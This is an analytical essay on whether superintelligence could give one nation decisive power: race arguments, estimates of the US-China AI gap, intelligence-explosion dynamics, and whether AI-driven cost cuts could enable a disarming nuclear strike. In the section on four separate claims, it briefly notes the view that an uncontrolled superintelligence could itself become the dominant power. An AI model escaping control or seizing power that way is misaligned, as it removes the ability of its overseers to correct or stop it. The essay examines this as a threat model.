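# Superintelligence as a decisive instrument of national power, and how the world and its resources might be divided

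## What does it mean to call superintelligence a decisive instrument of national power?

Superintelligence is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) that would be far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, including scientific research and military planning. Some writers, company heads and officials, most of them American, believe that the first country to control such a system could dominate all others through military force or economic growth. Others argue that nuclear weapons, the spread of technology and the reactions of rivals would prevent this.

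In this debate, a "decisive" advantage is roughly one that no other kind of strength can offset. Most better weapons don't give a country that kind of advantage. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of OpenAI (the company behind ChatGPT), argues in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that a country that falls behind in stealth or hypersonic missiles can compensate with strengths elsewhere, but that nothing would compensate for lacking superintelligence.

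### The vocabulary

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, which is well short of superintelligence. A country might move quickly from AGI to superintelligence through an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that improves AI, their improved successors do that research better, and progress accelerates.

Two more terms come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead, in technology and other areas, large enough to achieve complete world domination. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) uses "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can fend off any internal or external threat to its supremacy and control the main features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation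 of territory. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship or a powerful enough machine.

A decisive strategic advantage is something an actor has, while a singleton is a condition of the whole world. A country could have the advantage and never use it. A singleton could also arise without anyone ever having that advantage, if enough people came to support one as a solution to arms races and similar coordination failures.

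Nuclear deterrence means threatening nuclear retaliation to keep an enemy from attacking. A state has a secure second strike if it could still retaliate with devastating nuclear force after suffering an attack.

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) treat AGI as still to come, though they cite a few writers who say it has arrived. They think the early stages of an intelligence explosion are arguably already visible, because AI coding agents now do a crucial part of the engineering of new AI. In a 2023 survey they cite, 2,778 experts gave AI a 50% chance of outperforming humans at nearly all tasks by 2047, but many people now expect AGI within a decade.

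### From a philosopher's note to government policy

Bostrom's note was about whether intelligent life on Earth would eventually form a singleton, not about national rivalry. He thought this more likely than not, and he listed a decisive lead in AI as one of several routes, alongside molecular nanotechnology. He wrote that whoever had the lead could use it to keep others from catching up. He also warned that a single state, an elite group or even one person might use it to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources. One advantage he saw in forming a singleton beforehand was that it might distribute the gains more fairly.

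*Superintelligence* turned the remark into an argument about timing. According to KatjaGrace's (2014) chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7*, Bostrom reasoned that a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if its lead over the next project is big enough, and that the size of the lead depends mostly on how fast AI improves once it takes off. If progress keeps accelerating, a runner-up that started only slightly later may be far inferior when the leader reaches superintelligence. He expected governments that foresaw this to monitor the projects or take them over.

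In a reply on the same page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better tool still does research more slowly than the rest of the world combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold gain in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which Christiano thought conceivable but unlikely. His objection applies well to a company or laboratory but less well to a superpower. A country that already produces a quarter of world output would only have to triple its productivity to match all other countries combined, if their productivity stayed the same.

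The national version of the idea took hold in 2024. Mateusz, in an essay written at the research organisation Convergence Analysis, traces it to two texts. One was *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, who wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The other was Aschenbrenner's series, especially the chapter "The Free World Must Prevail". Earlier talk of an "AI race" with China had mostly left unclear whether the countries were competing for market share or for world dominance.

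Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness describes billions of automated scientists compressing a century of military progress into less than a decade. It estimates that a lead of one to three years could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. By his figures, the coalition had weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's and won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 31 tanks and had 292 dead, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks and had 20,000 to 50,000 dead. He thinks such an advantage would probably hold even against a nuclear-armed opponent, and that a lead of only months might be enough if the intelligence explosion were fast enough.

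The Gulf War is fair evidence that a lead of two or three decades in conventional arms wins battles. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the war has no bearing on whether superintelligence could produce a lead of that size within a year or two. Aschenbrenner only projects that it could, and he concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow progress.

Within months the idea had reached an official document, the *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which Congress created in 2000 to advise it. In its top recommendation, the Commission urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI, modelled on the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. It proposed multiyear contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a priority rating from the defence secretary for the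 supplies they need. All 12 members approved the report. The Commission wrote that AGI "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which describes superintelligence.

Axios (2025) found broad support in both American parties for outcompeting China. The case for a race with China in particular was weaker. The Obsolete Newsletter, by a freelance journalist, called the evidence behind the recommendation "threadbare". According to Mateusz, the main complaint was that the Commission cited no evidence that the Chinese government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. The USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) at least discusses Chinese AI at length, with a chapter on China's attempt to control the whole industry, from silicon wafers to finished models.

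By 2026 President Donald Trump was talking this way. Rendall and colleagues quote his September statement, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and his insistence that the United States leads China and will continue to. In November, at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he called the United States the "world leader in superintelligence" and rejected any "globalist regulation" of it, according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

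CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". So when Trump claims the lead in superintelligence, he means AI as it exists now, not a machine that outthinks the best humans at nearly everything. The phrase "whoever wins, wins" could mean anything from having a larger economy to controlling the world.

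Xi takes a different line in public. He said in Shanghai in July that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", and The Daily Jagran also reports his warning that unequal access could create "new historical injustices" and his plan for an open-source AI community among the BRICS countries, a bloc that includes China, India and Russia. He clearly thinks AI matters to a nation's standing, but he has not said that it could settle the contest between nations. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. However, public speeches are weak evidence of intent, since a government planning to race would have good reason to keep quiet about it.

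The two governments share one position. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said after the Shenzhen meeting that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and Chinese state media reported that Xi asked for AI to remain "under human control". Yet in the same interview, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Bessent said the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

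### Four claims that people run together

"Whoever gets superintelligence first will dominate the world" sounds like one claim. It is at least four:

1. Superintelligence is possible, and near enough to matter to the states that exist today.
2. One state gets it well before the rest.
3. That state can control it.
4. Control of it yields domination.

Dropping any one of these assumptions changes the outcome. If superintelligence is out of reach, for example, AI may still automate a great deal of work and make some countries much richer, but it remains one powerful technology among others. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this family of views the "replacement doctrine". Its proponents expect no military technology that lets one actor prevail over everyone else.

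Several states might instead get superintelligence at about the same time, because the leader was not far enough ahead or because rivals stole or sabotaged its work. No state would then dominate. Mateusz expects something like the Cold War in that case, with two sides holding far more destructive weapons than before, neither daring to strike first, and a constant risk that a proxy war escalates.

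If one state builds superintelligence well ahead of the others but cannot control it, the superintelligence may well dominate instead of the state. Rendall and colleagues write that it "might itself become the hierarch". Amadori and colleagues call the view that we are heading for this outcome the "extinction doctrine", and the view that the winner stays in charge the "dominance doctrine". The two camps agree on nearly everything else, including the speed of progress and the enormous power of the result. Evidence that superintelligence would be overwhelmingly powerful therefore increases both the hope of dominance and the fear of losing control, but does not help decide between the two doctrines.

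A state might also have a superintelligence before anyone else, keep it under firm control, and still be unable to dominate. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect a nuclear arsenal even from a superintelligent attacker. Brilliant designs must also go through procurement and production before they become weapons. However, there are several possible routes to domination (a disarming strike, cyberattack, economic growth), and the state would need only one to succeed.

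Since all four claims must hold, being confident in each does not justify being equally confident in the conclusion. Someone who gives each claim an 80 per cent chance, assuming the ones before it hold, should give the conclusion about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). At 90 per cent each, the conclusion has about a 66 per cent chance. These numbers are only for illustration.

The claims are also in tension. A very fast intelligence explosion makes a small head start more likely to become a large one, but it also leaves less time to make sure that the system obeys. Aschenbrenner recognizes this problem in Situational Awareness. He wants a lead of about two years, so that the leader can give up some of it, perhaps six months in the middle of the explosion, to work on safety. But he also thinks that a lead of months might be decisive. If he is right about that, a state with a short lead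 could have to choose between keeping control of its system and staying ahead of its rival.

A reader could accept all four claims above and still think the race a terrible idea. Mateusz points out that the argument for racing also needs the premises that American dominance would be good and that a race remains the best bet even after other countries react by starting their own projects or attacking.

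### Three grades of advantage

"Domination" is also too broad a term, because it can describe three levels of power. A state with the best AI might only be stronger than its rivals, getting better terms in negotiations and probably winning a war, but with heavy losses. It might be able to coerce them on most matters, such as trade, territory or alliances, while they keep their governments and some power to refuse. Or it might be able to permanently impose any outcome it likes. Only this third level is a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

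These are very different. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as countries where the United States was far stronger by every measure and still failed to get the political result it wanted. Iraq appears on both sides of the argument, but the two uses are compatible, because American forces beat the Iraqi army quickly and American governments then could not produce the Iraq they wanted. Winning the war depended far more on technology than what came afterwards did.

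He also offers the Sentinelese, a people of at most a few hundred with stone-age tools, who have driven off all attempts at contact on their island in the Bay of Bengal. This example is weaker, because any modern navy could easily take the island. The islanders keep it because nobody wants it enough to kill them for it. But the example shows why it matters that Mateusz defines his top grade as the ability to impose one's values at an acceptable moral cost. Bostrom's definition has no such condition, so a government indifferent to casualties could dominate with a much smaller lead than a scrupulous one would need.

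A state that has the means to dominate others may not use them. Commenters on KatjaGrace's summary disagreed about whether the United States could have taken over the world after 1945, when only it had atomic bombs. One thought it could have done so by bombing Soviet cities and building more bombs quickly. Another answered that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Nobody can settle that question, but the United States never tried, and the Soviet Union had its own bomb by 1949. A third commenter, drawing on Bostrom's point about risk aversion, argued that a government facing equal odds of supremacy and ruin would probably decline the gamble.

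Permanence is the hardest part of the top grade to reach. Bostrom wrote in 2005 that a singleton might be "perpetually stable" if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop challengers from within. Outside challengers are a more immediate problem for a state, and stopping them could move it from the middle grade to the top one. Amadori and colleagues describe how a state with a decisive lead could force every other AI programme to stop, by threat or by attack, and so make its position permanent. A state that can coerce its rivals on most matters would need to succeed on just that one. But rivals would have more reason to refuse this demand than any other, and a rival with a secure second strike could back its refusal with nuclear weapons.

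## Could a lead of a few months become one that rivals cannot close?

People usually measure a lead in AI by how many months ago the leader's best system was as good as the follower's is now. The size of the advantage those months give depends on how fast AI is improving. Suppose some measure of capability doubles every four months. A country four months ahead then has a system that scores twice as high. If AI took over the research and progress ran ten times faster, the measure would double every 12 days. A four-month lead would then span ten doublings, and the leader's system would score about a thousand times as high.

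With a lead of L days and a doubling time of D days, the leader is ahead by a factor of $2^{L/D}$:

| Doubling time | Four-month lead | One-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 2 | 1.2 |
| 30 days | 16 | 2 |
| 12 days | 1,024 | 5.7 |

The thousandfold figure depends on the follower retracing the leader's path exactly, four months late. Once the follower entered its own fast phase, both would be doubling every 12 days, so the factor would stay at about a thousand. But the follower may not need to repeat every step, because it knows which methods worked and may have better AI models for its research than the leader had at the same stage. If that cut the gap from four months to one, the factor would fall to about six.

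The leader's progress might also level off. A follower with as many chips would then reach the same ceiling four months later, ending the lead. On these assumptions, no lead lasts forever by itself, so to keep its lead, the leader would have to stop the follower while still far ahead.

What is doubling also matters. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out that the same progress in computer chess can look steady or explosive. Chess programs have gained Elo points (the usual chess rating) at a roughly constant rate, but Elo is logarithmic, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Multiplying those odds by 1,024 adds about 1,200 Elo points. You can use either number to predict who will probably win a chess game, but nobody has a similar way to convert AI test scores into military or economic power.

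### Can AI research speed itself up?

Going from a four-month doubling to a 12-day one takes a tenfold speed-up, which would probably have to come from AI doing AI research. Ord sets out the model that economists use for this. Write A for the efficiency of AI algorithms, meaning how much they get out of a given amount of computing power:

$$\dot{A} = \delta L^{\lambda} A^{1-\beta}$$

Here $\dot{A}$ is the rate of improvement, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. λ is at most 1, because researchers duplicate some of one another's work, and β is positive, because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of human researchers, the growth rate falls over time. But once AI can do the research, more efficient algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so L rises in proportion to A. The exponent on A becomes 1 + λ − β. If λ is greater than β, each doubling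 takes less time than the one before.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that philosophers disagree about the singularity hypothesis, the idea that self-improving AI would soon leave human intelligence far behind. David Thorstad argues against it, partly on the grounds that good ideas get harder to find and that one slow part of the research process can hold up the rest. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson have written a reply.

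History supports Thorstad's claim that ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence from industries ranging from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has taken ever more research effort. But in most of those industries the product did little or none of the research, so although the record is good evidence that β is large, it is poor evidence that β would outweigh a growing supply of AI researchers.

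Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI progress can already sustain its own acceleration, without companies hiring more people or buying more chips. On their figures, this happens if each doubling of algorithmic efficiency more than doubles research effort. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many tests. Doubling efficiency raises the index by about 4.5 points, so each point would have to add about 15 per cent to research effort.

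The actual gain seems to be smaller. Engineers at Anthropic reported that its Claude models made them four times as productive, after the models had gained 16 points. That is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. In a 2026 survey by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, technical workers put their own gain at 1.4 to 2 times.

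The calculation is rough, as Cunningham and colleagues say, and changing one input could reverse its result. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but they also list an estimate of ten times. Using ten, with no other changes, lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, below the 9 per cent. But AI companies now put far more computing power into research done by AI than they did in 2024, and counting that would raise the threshold again. The 9 per cent is also an average since early 2025, and the gain per point has probably been rising.

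The companies' own figures are rising too. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its Mythos Preview model beat human researchers 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing power going to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months, so it must have started below 1 per cent. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, and OpenAI's figure measures how much it uses AI, not how much faster its research goes. These figures are evidence that AI now does a good deal of the work, but not that it has sped up research by anything like ten times.

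Forecasts differ on how soon that might change. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a 60 per cent chance that some AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. In a 2025 METR study, experts and forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that growth in "effective compute" (computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would triple in speed by 2029. The median estimate was 20 per cent among the experts and 8 per cent among the forecasters.

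A speed-up might also be limited to tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as coding and mathematics. Cunningham and colleagues think this is more likely in the near term than a general speed-up. A country could then be far ahead at writing training code but only slightly ahead at designing missiles or running an army.

Even a general acceleration could have a limit on its speed. An AI system has to exist before it can help build the next one, and Ord calls the time each round of this loop takes the "generation time". It ranges from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for a new kind of chipmaking machine. Ord proves that capability can't become infinite at a finite date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero, and he thinks it very unlikely that it can shrink that far.

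If each round of self-improvement takes some minimum time and adds a fixed percentage, progress settles into a fast but steady exponential, which would limit the advantage a lead of a few months can give. If the fastest possible doubling took a month, for example, a four-month lead would never put the leader more than a factor of 16 ahead. Ord still expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. He also notes that a tenfold speed-up, even without an intelligence explosion, would deliver a decade of human-speed progress every year.

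### What keeps a follower close

China is the obvious follower, and much of its progress depends on American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind the United States and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't draw on that work.

Chinese companies have many ways to catch up with American ones. They can use distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one. They can also adopt efficiency gains that American companies have already proven, and train on the same specialised data for less money. Ideas spread through researchers' blog posts and at San Francisco house parties, and spies can steal secrets or the models themselves.

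The main thing holding China back is a shortage of chips. According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power. The Institute for Progress estimates, as cited in Heffernan's *United States vs China* (2026), that an advantage of that size would imply a lead of about 13 months, and that distillation lets Chinese companies make up about half of that lead.

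Sixteen times the computing power may sound as if it should buy more than a year. But each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. On figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, the computing power used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year, and algorithms have become about three times as efficient. Together that is a 12- to 15-fold increase every year, so a 16-fold advantage is worth about 12 or 13 months. (This treats a country's total computing power as if it all went into training one model, which it doesn't.)

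American export controls aim to keep China short of chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported in November that these controls and a crackdown on distillation were putting Chinese AI companies under pressure, and that their models could fall up to nine months behind. Heffernan cites a Goldman Sachs projection that the big American cloud companies would spend about $764 billion in 2026, mostly on AI infrastructure, against about $102 billion for China's largest technology companies. American critics say the controls leak, and have accused Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, of training partly on restricted American chips in countries such as Thailand. China's embassy called the accusations entirely unfounded.

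Theft could close the gap faster than anything else. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training, and whoever copies them has the model. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can stop a determined attack by a well-resourced state. AI companies are generally at level 2 or 3, and a few months of quick fixes would not get them to level 4 or 5. If this is right, a leader can't count on keeping a large advantage, because a rival could steal each new version.

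But a thief gets the model without the chips to run it on. If a rival with a sixteenth of the leader's computing power stole the world's best model for doing AI research, it could run only a sixteenth as many copies. If research speed grows with the square root of the number of researchers, which is a guess, the leader would still progress four times as fast. The rival would immediately start falling behind again and would have to keep stealing newer models to keep up.

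Secrecy could also widen the gap. China can distil American models because American companies sell access to them. A government that thought its system could bring world supremacy would probably end those sales, at least for its best models, and the 13- to 14-month estimate of the gap would then be more accurate than the six- to seven-month one. The leader would lose revenue that now helps buy its chips.

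If AI systems did nearly all the research, few humans would understand the latest methods. A rival would have fewer people to hire or bribe, and would learn less from casual conversation. But it would gain more from a successful theft, because copying a single system would give it the research team as well as the results.

### How large is the gap now?

The figures that get the most attention compare open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, with closed ones, which companies keep on their own computers. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that, since January, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or eight ECI points. But Epoch AI also estimates that the frontier rises 14 points a year, and at that rate eight points would take nearly seven months. The two gaps probably differ because progress comes in jumps. An open model can match a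 closed model that is only four months old while a newer closed model is already well ahead.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, measured only cyber skills. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting software flaws. The models also attacked a simulated company network, where a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The best open model, GLM-5.2, matched closed models released four months earlier on the short tasks and almost seven months earlier on the network. In 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyber skills in October 2026.

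The gap between open and closed models overlaps with the gap between the United States and China, because most leading Chinese companies release their best models openly. But the two gaps are not the same, since an American company can publish an open model and a Chinese one can keep its best model closed. For national power, open weights matter mainly because they limit how long any country can keep a capability to itself. That limit depends on companies continuing to publish.

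Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, was about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI found the same model five months behind on its short cyber tasks and more than seven months behind on the simulated network. The measured gap for a single model can therefore vary by a few months depending on the test.

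In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that China had "caught up". *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that, on tests that Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19.

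Kimi K3 trailed the best American models on cyber tests that Moonshot didn't choose. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. On average, the most capable models used about 20 of these flaws to take full control of the target, while Kimi K3 did this with none of them. On a simulated network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and the best American models reached 28.5, though Kimi K3 did finish the whole attack once in ten tries. These tests were preliminary and covered only cyber skills. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. It seems plausible that copying a rival's answers transfers common skills better than rare and difficult ones.

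More generally, public tests may make followers look closer to the leaders than they are. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't train on, and finds that the public ones understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Some of the outside companies that host the open models for testers run them badly, which may explain part of the difference.

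The claim of near parity in Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance* (2026) is weaker still. It rests on a figure from Stanford's AI Index, which puts the best American model 2.7 per cent ahead. Heffernan gives the underlying scores as 1,503 and 1,464 on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. These scores work like chess ratings, so a percentage difference between them is meaningless. The 39-point gap means that people prefer the American model about 56 per cent of the time. That is a small lead, but it measures popularity with users, and most people's questions are too easy to separate the best models.

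Six to eight months is a fair estimate of the lead in released models in 2026. Nobody outside the companies can compare the models they haven't released, and those would matter most in a race to superintelligence.

### Does a rival have to be level?

At 14 ECI points a year, a seven-month lead is about eight points, which Epoch AI likens to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Nobody thinks having GPT-5.5 while a rival has GPT-5 lets a country rule the world. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think something similar may hold at much higher levels. Perhaps no single step is decisive, although people who favour racing seem to imagine a level of AI that dominates even the level just below it. To dominate, a country might need AI at level 30 while its rival is stuck at level 15. A rival at level 29 could find most of the same weaknesses in its own defences and fix them.

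They add that military strength may depend mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which better AI doesn't supply right away. They also cite work by Ding and Dafoe on earlier general-purpose technologies, which suggests that a lead in AI is rather unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance.

This is a good objection at today's speed of progress, but it weakens as progress accelerates, because a few months could then separate level 15 from level 30. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that self-improving algorithms might produce such a lead, and call it an open question whether anyone could establish one.

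American policy doesn't rest on any particular answer to this question. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, and so should keep that lead as large as possible. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, describes asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and getting no clear answer. The lead needed depends on how fast AI is improving and how long the leader would take to turn better AI into power that its rival couldn't resist, so it can't be a fixed number of months. For example, a four-month lead is little use for a weapon that takes two years to build, unless the rival can't catch up in the meantime.

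## Could a state with superintelligence disarm a nuclear-armed rival?

A country with nuclear weapons can destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army, even if it has a much smaller economy and much worse AI than the enemy. To conquer such a country or dictate all its policies, a state with superintelligence would first have to take away its ability to retaliate.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Nikita Lalwani, who worked on technology policy at the White House, described three ways a state could disarm a nuclear-armed rival. It could destroy all of the rival's nuclear weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences that stop whatever the rival launches. A real attack would probably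 combine all three, because each makes the others easier.

### What an attacker would have to beat

Nuclear states usually keep their weapons in several forms, so that no single method of attack works against all of them. Missiles in underground silos are the easiest to find, since silos don't move. But destroying a silo takes almost a direct hit, and silo missiles can launch faster than any others. Many nuclear states plan to "launch on warning", which means firing back as soon as satellites and radars detect an attack, before the first warhead lands.

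Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks, which can hide in tunnels, under bridges or beneath netting and move at night. The United States has none because, according to Winter-Levy, Americans would be too alarmed to see nuclear weapons driven around their cities. Bombers can take off at short notice. Submarines are the hardest to find, and one can carry as many as 200 warheads. Britain relies on submarines alone.

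In peacetime, most of the trucks stay in their garrisons and only some of the submarines are at sea. A surprise attack would therefore be much easier than an attack during a crisis.

An attacker could also target the rival's command network. Lalwani counts more than 150 separate systems in the American network, including satellites that detect the heat of a launch, radars, flying command posts and radio links. Some countries have bunkers 700 metres underground, which could survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Winter-Levy considers cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to damage a command network, and also the hardest to assess. It might delay retaliation long enough for other weapons to hit their targets. But attackers would need lasting access to some of the best-protected networks in the world, and the rival could interpret any intrusion it discovered as the start of a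 war.

Even a completely successful attack might not prevent retaliation. Each of Britain's nuclear-armed submarines carries a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may order the commander to strike back if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union designed a system called Perimeter to allow retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. The political scientist Michael Horowitz notes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026) that experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. An attacker would still have to take it into account.

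### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

Govind Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a country with a large lead in AI might overcome all of this. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, lists six things that an attacker would have to do together:

1. Stop the rival from launching on warning, by striking too quickly or by interfering with its warning systems.
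2. Find all the nuclear submarines and destroy them within minutes.
3. Find and destroy all the mobile launchers.
4. Destroy all the silos.
5. Shoot down any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the nuclear taboo, meaning leaders' moral reluctance to use nuclear weapons at all.

Pimpale believes that none of these six tasks is physically impossible, and that nuclear states have been protected because doing all six on the necessary scale would cost too much.

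His main tool is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares the price of a weapon with the price of stopping it. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. A country that relies on missile defence has to spend $10 for every $1 its rival spends, and will lose unless it is vastly richer. But if interceptors cost only $100,000, the country building missiles has to spend $10 for every $1 the defender spends, and can no longer restore its deterrent just by building more missiles.

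Pimpale thinks AI could bring this about by automating the design, testing and management work that makes military hardware expensive. The rival's costs would stay the same, because its AI wouldn't be good enough to do the same. He assumes neither superintelligence nor better robots. His longer essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, is set in the mid-2030s, with AI that does most programming and routine office work.

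The attacker would use cheap engineering to carry out several huge projects at once. Fleets of radar satellites would search for trucks and submarine wakes, underwater drones would follow the submarines, and tens of thousands of interceptors would be stationed in orbit. Better guidance would also allow much smaller warheads, which Pimpale estimates could reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. He thinks this would make leaders more willing to consider an attack.

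The longer essay treats a surprise attack in peacetime as the easiest kind of disarming strike. The attacker would have to find only a few submarines, and could hit almost everything else at known locations before the other side's leaders had time to respond. Pimpale estimates that preparations would take two to five years once a country had a large enough lead in AI, and he thinks only the United States and China could try. The leading country could instead build everything openly and hope its rival would give in without a fight.

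These two versions are hard to combine, because a surprise attack requires the rival to stay relaxed, and thousands of new satellites and drones would be hard to miss. Pimpale suggests disguising weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as data centres, but admits that spies could expose the plan. A worried rival could respond without understanding the whole plan. It could send more submarines to sea and move its missile trucks out of their garrisons, which takes far less time than building a missile shield.

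### Would the weapons become cheap enough?

Pimpale's example requires interceptors to become 100 times cheaper, falling from $10 million to $100,000. But the same article forecasts that AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper. That would bring an interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. A country that could outspend its rival several times over might be happy with that, but the ratio would be even, not reversed. (The longer essay speaks of savings of "orders of magnitude", without settling on one figure.)

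Even a tenfold saving would be hard to achieve. Pimpale bases his case on the accounts of two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and sales, legal work and administration take another 21 or 22 per cent. He classes nearly all of the administration and most of the research as thinking work, which AI could take over. The other 31 to 51 per cent is the direct cost of the products, which includes materials, bought-in parts, physical labour and more engineering.

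If AI made all the research and administration free but changed nothing else, costs would fall to between 31 and 51 per cent of their present level, making the products two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, AI would also have to eliminate between two thirds and four fifths of the direct costs. For a hundredfold saving, everything, including metal, propellant and factory work, would have to cost 1 per cent of what the companies spend today.

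Pimpale's partial answer is that bought-in parts, like the finished rocket, are expensive because of the engineering behind them. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 although its components may be worth only a few thousand. Most of the price pays for design and testing, so direct costs can include a lot of engineering.

But star trackers are expensive partly because companies make so few of them, as Pimpale explains. A country that ordered 100,000 interceptors would spread the design costs over many units, with or without AI. Most of the remaining cost would be materials, factory work and physical tests, where AI saves the least if it has no robots. Interceptors might still become much cheaper, but a rival that mass-produced missiles or decoys would get the same kind of saving.

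Pimpale also cites an index of how exposed industries are to AI, which puts aerospace manufacturing at the 70th percentile, about level with real estate. The index is a reason to expect AI to help with the work, but we can't use it to estimate how much cheaper a missile would become.

One interceptor per missile would not be enough, because satellites in low orbit circle the Earth and most interceptors in space would be in the wrong place when a missile took off. If a rival put ten more missiles at a single base, the other side would need far more than ten extra interceptors to cover them. Pimpale's longer essay proposes about 100,000 interceptors. The scheme depends heavily on how far their price falls, since they would cost $1 trillion at $10 million each but $10 billion at $100,000 each, not including launches and replacements.

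Present missile defences are far from able to stop a large nuclear attack. According to Pimpale, the United States has 44 interceptors against long-range missiles, each with a 55 per cent chance of hitting. Firing four at each missile would raise the chance of stopping it to about 96 per cent, if the misses are independent, but would use up all 44 on 11 missiles. Winter-Levy says the United States is talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

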